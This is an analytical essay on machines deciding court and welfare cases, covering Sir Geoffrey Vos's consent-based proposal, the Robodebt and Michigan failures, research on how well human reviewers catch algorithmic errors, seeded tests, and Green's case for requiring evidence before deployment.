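Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, thinks that machines will decide some court cases, and that they should do so only if the parties agree. He expects cost to drive the change. He predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (April 2026) that programs would decide many routine cases as reliably as judges. One early candidate is personal injury damages, where much of the work is comparing the injury with those in recent cases.

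He requires consent because a final judicial decision is a person's last chance to assert her rights. A government may use AI to work out her pension, he argues, because she can still challenge the result in court. He says she should give up that final human decision only with fully informed consent, and only after legislation that follows a careful public debate.

Vos's *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (August 2026) examines the legal obstacles. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos doubts that a machine could ever be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He sees no objection in principle to commercial parties choosing something like the AI arbitrator. He also points out that people already accept machine decisions elsewhere. eBay reportedly handles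 60 million disputes a year and resolves 90 per cent of them without human intervention.

Vos admits that the line between a machine that decides and one that assists is hard to draw. If a judge receives 1,000 decisions, Vos expects that pressure of time and money will lead the judge to approve whatever the machine recommends. This is a serious problem for his proposal, because if the parties must consent to a machine's decision but not to its draft, a court could avoid asking for consent by having a judge sign every draft.

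Robodebt also complicates his pension example. Its victims could go to a tribunal, and some won. But most didn't know how the department had calculated their debts, and the department didn't apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone else. A right to challenge an automated decision in front of a person gives little protection if few people can use it and the agency learns nothing from those who do.

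### When agreeing is the only affordable choice

Vos's rule works best for two companies of similar size that can both afford to wait. Suppose instead that a plasterer is owed £3,000. A judge could hear her claim in a year, while a machine could decide it tomorrow. If she needs the money for rent, she will choose the machine, whatever she thinks of it. Even if someone explained the system to her perfectly, she would still have no real choice.

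The customer who owes the plasterer money has the opposite incentive. If he refuses consent, he can keep the £3,000 for another year. A rule that requires both parties to agree therefore lets whoever benefits from delay block the quick decision, even if the plasterer would have been happy with it.

Large organisations also know more about what they are agreeing to. An insurer could compare the machine's awards with judges' awards across thousands of injury claims before accepting the system. An injured person usually has only one claim and would have to trust somebody else's figures. Vos expects consent to become automatic as people realise how much quicker and cheaper machines are. Consent may then mean little more than ticking a box, which would be hard to reconcile with his demand that people understand what they are choosing.

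A government could make the choice more genuine by guaranteeing a human hearing within a fixed time, such as three months. Without that guarantee, it could save money by employing fewer judges and let longer waits drive people to choose the machine. It could also let the losing party ask a judge to decide the case afresh. Nobody would then give up the last chance that Vos wants to protect, so it would matter much less whether the first agreement was free. But the customer could use that right to delay payment again, unless the court made him hand over the money while he waited.

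### What the failures had in common

The table leaves out the tools in Frankfurt and Taiwan, which were meant to leave the decision to a judge.

| System | Stakes | Discretion | Consent | How to challenge it | Who had to prove the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Often thousands of dollars, from people on low incomes | None in the calculation | None | Tribunal, but notices didn't explain the debt | Recipient, in practice |
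| Michigan | Benefits, a large penalty and a finding of fraud | Judgment about dishonesty | None | Hearing, if the claimant learned of the finding in time | Claimant, in practice |
| German tax | A year's tax bill | Little in routine cases | None | Free objection within a month | Taxpayer declares, office can check |
| Estonian payment order | A small debt | None, because nobody examines the claim | None, but the debtor can stop it | Objection without reasons | Creditor, if the debtor objects |
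| AI arbitrator | A construction claim | Some, in reading contracts and evidence | Both parties | Few grounds once the award is final | Mainly the party making the claim |

The clearest difference between the failures and the other cases is who had to prove the facts. In both failures, an agency made an accusation on weak evidence and left the other person to disprove it. Consent doesn't explain the difference, since German taxpayers never agreed to automation. Nor does the amount of discretion, since Robodebt failed while applying a fixed formula. This is only a handful of cases, and they differ in many other ways, but there is a plausible reason why the burden of proof would matter. Many people don't answer official letters, so a system that treats silence as proof will produce false debts even if it does everything else correctly.

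The lack of human reviewers only partly explains these failures. In 2015, before the online system began, staff at the Australian department handled cases manually but still used averages to raise debts when people didn't respond. In Michigan, averaging accounted for about a third of the findings involving staff that the agency had re-examined by May 2017. Officials who approve each debt under an unlawful rule will still approve unlawful debts unless they are willing and able to question the rule.

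The officers who checked Australian files before Robodebt would have done much better, because their job was to find out what people had earned. But the government could not have kept their checks and still run the scheme it wanted. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken officers about 43 years to check at 20,000 files a year. Income averaging removed the need to ask employers anything, and the projected savings depended on that. So the unlawful averaging rule and the missing reviewers weren't really separate causes, because the rule let the government do without reviewers.

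Software can also keep applying a rule after the law has changed. In *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined this problem in a later Australian system that cancelled job seekers' payments. Officials had told the Ombudsman in November 2024 that some of the cancellations might be unlawful. Terry Carney, whose work had helped one tribunal member to reject averaging, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since Robodebt give individuals better protection but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems.

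## What makes human review effective?

Courts and agencies usually buy drafting software to save time, but careful review uses up the time saved. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, Sir Geoffrey Vos expects a judge given 1,000 machine decisions to approve them, and he also pointed out that AI can advise a judge much faster than she can check the advice.

If the judge spends 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 decisions, she needs about 333 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks. At two minutes each, she finishes in about 33 hours.

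Most adults read ordinary prose at around 240 words a minute, so they can read about a page in two minutes. In that time, the judge could check whether the outcome on the last page follows from the reasons just above it. Or, if each citation takes the half minute that Chandrachud allowed, she could look up four and read nothing else. She has no time to compare the draft with the file, so she won't notice if the software added up the wages wrongly or left out a tenant's letter. In 20 minutes, she could read the draft and several pages of evidence. That is plenty for the overpayment case, where two payslips settle the matter, but far too little for a long trial.

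An office therefore needs to know how long a careful check takes before it decides how many drafts to give each person. Regulators have started to publish tools for this planning. The Dutch data protection authority consulted on one, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes setting a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that people do no other work while they oversee a system. But it gives no method for setting the maximum, so an office could satisfy that item with a limit of 200 drafts per eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each.

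### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer could decide the case before seeing the machine's answer. She then can't copy it, and if the two answers differ, she has a reason to look at the case again.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues had participants judge defendants in mock criminal cases, using advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong advice made participants less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own judgment.

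Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of making people think before they accept a machine's answer, including asking for their own decision first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explaining the machine's answer did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an agency that lets its staff choose their favorite software could end up with the version that helps them catch the fewest errors.

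Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, lists having the reviewer decide first among the remedies that deserve more research. This takes time because she has to read the file. With draft rulings, she could note the outcome she would reach and the most important facts before opening the draft, and the agency would still save the time she would have spent writing. The agency could also record how often she changed her mind and later check whether she was right to.

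### Explanations and confidence scores

In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's recommendations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The EDPS's 2025 briefing describes one experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients they had read about. Their choices got worse when the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easy-to-understand explanation. Green cites another experiment in which explanations increased people's trust in the algorithm even though the explanations had nothing to do with how it worked.

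Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see how the model calculated a price were worse at correcting its large errors, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

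Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce reliance on wrong answers when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easy to check. In the overpayment case, the payment dates on the payslips would let the officer spot the mistake in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about why earnings of £900 reduce the benefit would give her nothing to check.

The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, which show how sure the software is of each answer. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that such scores helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions but didn't make their decisions more accurate. They suggest that for decisions to improve, the person also needs to know something the model doesn't. The scores also have to be right, so that about 90 per cent of drafts scored at 90 per cent are correct. An agency can find this out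 only by checking a sample.

### Reasons, training and a second reviewer

Some agencies require officials to give a written reason and get a supervisor's approval whenever they depart from the system's recommendation. Green lists this requirement among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. Because it means agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, an agency could require a reason either way, as long as the reason for agreeing must cite something in the file, such as the date on a payslip.

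Some evidence suggests that human review is more effective when reviewers have to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people using an automated aid made fewer errors if they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. But an official could now ask a language model to write her reasons, which would defeat the purpose of requiring them.

Telling people about a machine's limits seems to achieve little. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing if a list of warnings came with it. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača later tested a warning of this kind, and Crootof and colleagues report that it had limited effects. Letting people see a machine fail looks more promising. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues showed some of them a decision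 aid's failures during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some risk of over-relying on it remained.

An employer's priorities can also weaken the effect of training. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some used an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others used one without that feature. According to the EDPS briefing, the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Caseworkers who are judged by how many files they close may well put that target ahead of fairness too.

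A second reviewer helps only if she catches errors that the first one misses. If each misses 40 per cent of errors, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, the agency pays for two reviewers but still catches only 60 per cent. The students in Skitka's study did no better in pairs than alone. According to the EDPS briefing, two people who work without seeing each other's decisions avoid the bias that the first judgment can introduce. An official who checks a colleague's signed decision could defer to the colleague as well as to the machine.

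### Sending people the doubtful cases

An agency can also save its reviewers' time for the drafts most likely to be wrong. In the running example of 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong, the software might mark 200 as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones. Reviewers could then spend 20 minutes on each of the 200, or about 67 hours in total.

Reviewers would also find an error in about every sixth file instead of every twentieth, which should help them stay alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for objects in images. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

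Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish randomised trial that tested a similar approach in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, software rated the risk of every scan, and then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan. The group with software needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the sorting may not explain all of the extra cancers found. A radiologist still looked at every scan, whereas the agency in the example would send out 800 drafts that nobody had read.

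Those 800 drafts would contain 15 errors, probably including some that the software made with high confidence. An audit of 10 per cent of the drafts, the example rate in the EDPS checklist, would find only one or two of the errors.

### Seeded tests

An office can adopt all of these remedies and still not know how many errors its reviewers catch. It can measure this with a seeded test, in which it puts drafts with known errors into the review queue and counts how many of those errors the reviewers find.

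Airports test their security screeners with Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic images of dangerous objects to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. The screener finds out immediately whether she spotted or missed the false object, so the test also trains her and gives her a reason to keep looking. But if the false objects make her more alert, the results will overstate how well she would do without them.

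A detection rate from a small test is very uncertain. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her measured rate is 60 per cent. The standard error of a proportion p after n tests is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.07. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 46 to 74 per cent for her true rate, so a colleague who catches 35 may be no better. Even an officer who catches all 50 could plausibly miss about 6 per cent in the long run.

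With the same measured rate, the range narrows to 53 to 67 per cent with 200 tests and 57 to 63 per cent with 1,000. Twenty officers can reach 1,000 with 50 tests each, so an agency can measure the office's overall performance long before it can rank individual officers.

A reviewer who rejected every draft would catch 100 per cent of the planted errors, so the office also needs to include drafts that it knows are correct and count how many the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes. An invented precedent is much easier to find than a missing letter, so a high overall detection rate could simply mean that most of the planted errors were easy. The test also can't measure how well reviewers catch errors that nobody thought to plant.

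### Testing with other people's cases

The EDPS checklist recommends planted anomalies only where they don't harm the operators' performance or affect individuals. A planted anomaly in airport screening may delay a bag's owner by a few seconds, but a judge who misses a planted error could sign a false ruling against a real person. Software could block the ruling before it went out, but the judge might still have the false version of events in mind when she went back to the real file.

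It is safer to test reviewers on closed cases. The court could change the names, ask several experienced judges to agree on the right outcome, and then plant an error in a new draft decision. The tests still use time that reviewers could spend on cases where people are waiting for a decision, since 50 tests of 20 minutes each take almost 17 hours.

Judges and officers should know that some files are tests, even if they don't know which ones. They may then dismiss a strange but genuine case as a test, so they need a rule to treat every file as real. The court also has to decide who sees the results. If a justice ministry could rank judges by detection rate, it would have a new way to put pressure on them, and with 50 tests each, much of the ranking would be due to luck. The court could publish its overall rate and give individual results only to the judges concerned.

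Someone also has to monitor the system's drafts across the whole court. *Judges-in-the-loop* considers the possibility that courts will ask the judges who use a high-risk system to oversee it under the EU's AI Act. A judge sees only her own cases, so she can't tell whether a strange draft is a single mistake or part of a pattern. The EDPS checklist says operators should be able to halt the entire system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. That power is much more useful if someone collects suspicious drafts from all the judges.

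### Green's case for proof before use

Green would require agencies to have evidence that human oversight works before they use an algorithm that relies on it. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that people must be free to override the algorithm, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect of them.

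Green also argues that oversight policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court worried that COMPAS might be inaccurate or biased, and relied on judges' discretion to address these problems. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

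Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who make or adopt a system to the people who review its output. After facial recognition software led the Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the human investigators. But the investigators had not decided to use the software, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

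Green proposes a two-stage process that begins with the agency justifying the algorithm in writing. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should also decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The tests would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the results after launch.

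In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and decides whether to approve it. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

The demand for evidence is the most convincing part of this proposal, and seeded tests could supply some of it. But an agency could test its software on unhurried volunteers and then give its staff 2.4 minutes a file, so the tests need to use the real workload. A council vote adds legitimacy, but councillors might approve a weak system because it saves money. The bail studies suggest that refusing an algorithm doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Green accepts that better design might improve oversight and calls this an open question. He adds that even perfect oversight would not make an unjust use of an algorithm just, and might make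 that use harder to oppose.

### What is the person there to do?

An agency can't test whether a human reviewer does her job well until it has decided what the job is. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person in the loop might have. She might correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people affected, or take responsibility. She might also stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people use the system.

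Seeded tests measure only how well a reviewer corrects errors. A clerk who helps claimants with an online form may never find a software fault and still be good at her work. An officer whose role is to slow the process down has failed if she approves a file in 20 seconds, even if the draft was correct. If an agency asks one person to fill both roles and also clear a backlog, she can't do the job.

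Crootof and colleagues want policymakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, instead of just adding a person to the machine. They describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. A notice on the screens showed which station was steering the ship, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. In a benefits office, a badly placed override button could similarly cause errors that look like an officer's carelessness.

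### Separate tasks for machine and judge

Some legal scholars argue that software that assists a judge can do more harm than software that openly decides cases. A government that lets a machine decide alone needs a law permitting it and has a strong reason to test the machine thoroughly. If a judge stays in charge, the government may accept weaker software and count on her to correct its errors. If she then approves whatever the software recommends, it in effect decides the cases without legislative approval.

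Whether this is right in a particular court depends partly on how many errors the judge catches. Suppose a government would let software decide alone only if it made no more than 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but would give judges software that makes 50. Even if the judges introduced no new errors, they would have to correct more than 30 of the 50, or over 60 per cent, for claimants to be better off than with the more accurate software deciding alone. The argument also assumes that governments are stricter about software that decides alone, and Robodebt is a clear counterexample.

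The same scholars propose giving machines and judges separate tasks. Software could transcribe hearings or remove names from judgments, while judges would decide the cases. Where tasks are too closely connected to separate, a court would have to choose either the software or the judge, even if that meant banning software from the work. Close collaboration can also make a ruling harder to explain. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* finds an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically how a system reached its result. A judge who works through a ruling with a language model for an hour is clearly responsible for it, but it may be impossible to say which parts of the reasoning were hers.

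This proposal is hard to apply to summaries. In a dispute over a damp flat, the tenant and landlord might have exchanged 300 pages of messages. The software's summary mentions that the tenant complained several times in the spring, but omits the single message showing that the landlord knew about the damp on 3 March. His liability depends on when he first knew. Deciding whether that date belongs in the summary requires knowing which legal question matters, and that is already part of judging the case.

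A task is probably separate enough from the decision if someone can check the result without deciding the case. A transcript passes this test because anyone can compare it with the recording. A list of every message with its date and sender also passes. A summary doesn't, because two careful lawyers who disagree about who should win may therefore disagree about what to include.

Courts needn't ban summaries for that reason. Both parties could check the summary first, as they do in the American Arbitration Association's procedure, though this works much less well if one party has no lawyer. A judge could also use the summary as a guide to the file and read the original documents on every point that affects the outcome. She would still miss the message of 3 March if the summary left it out and neither party mentioned it.
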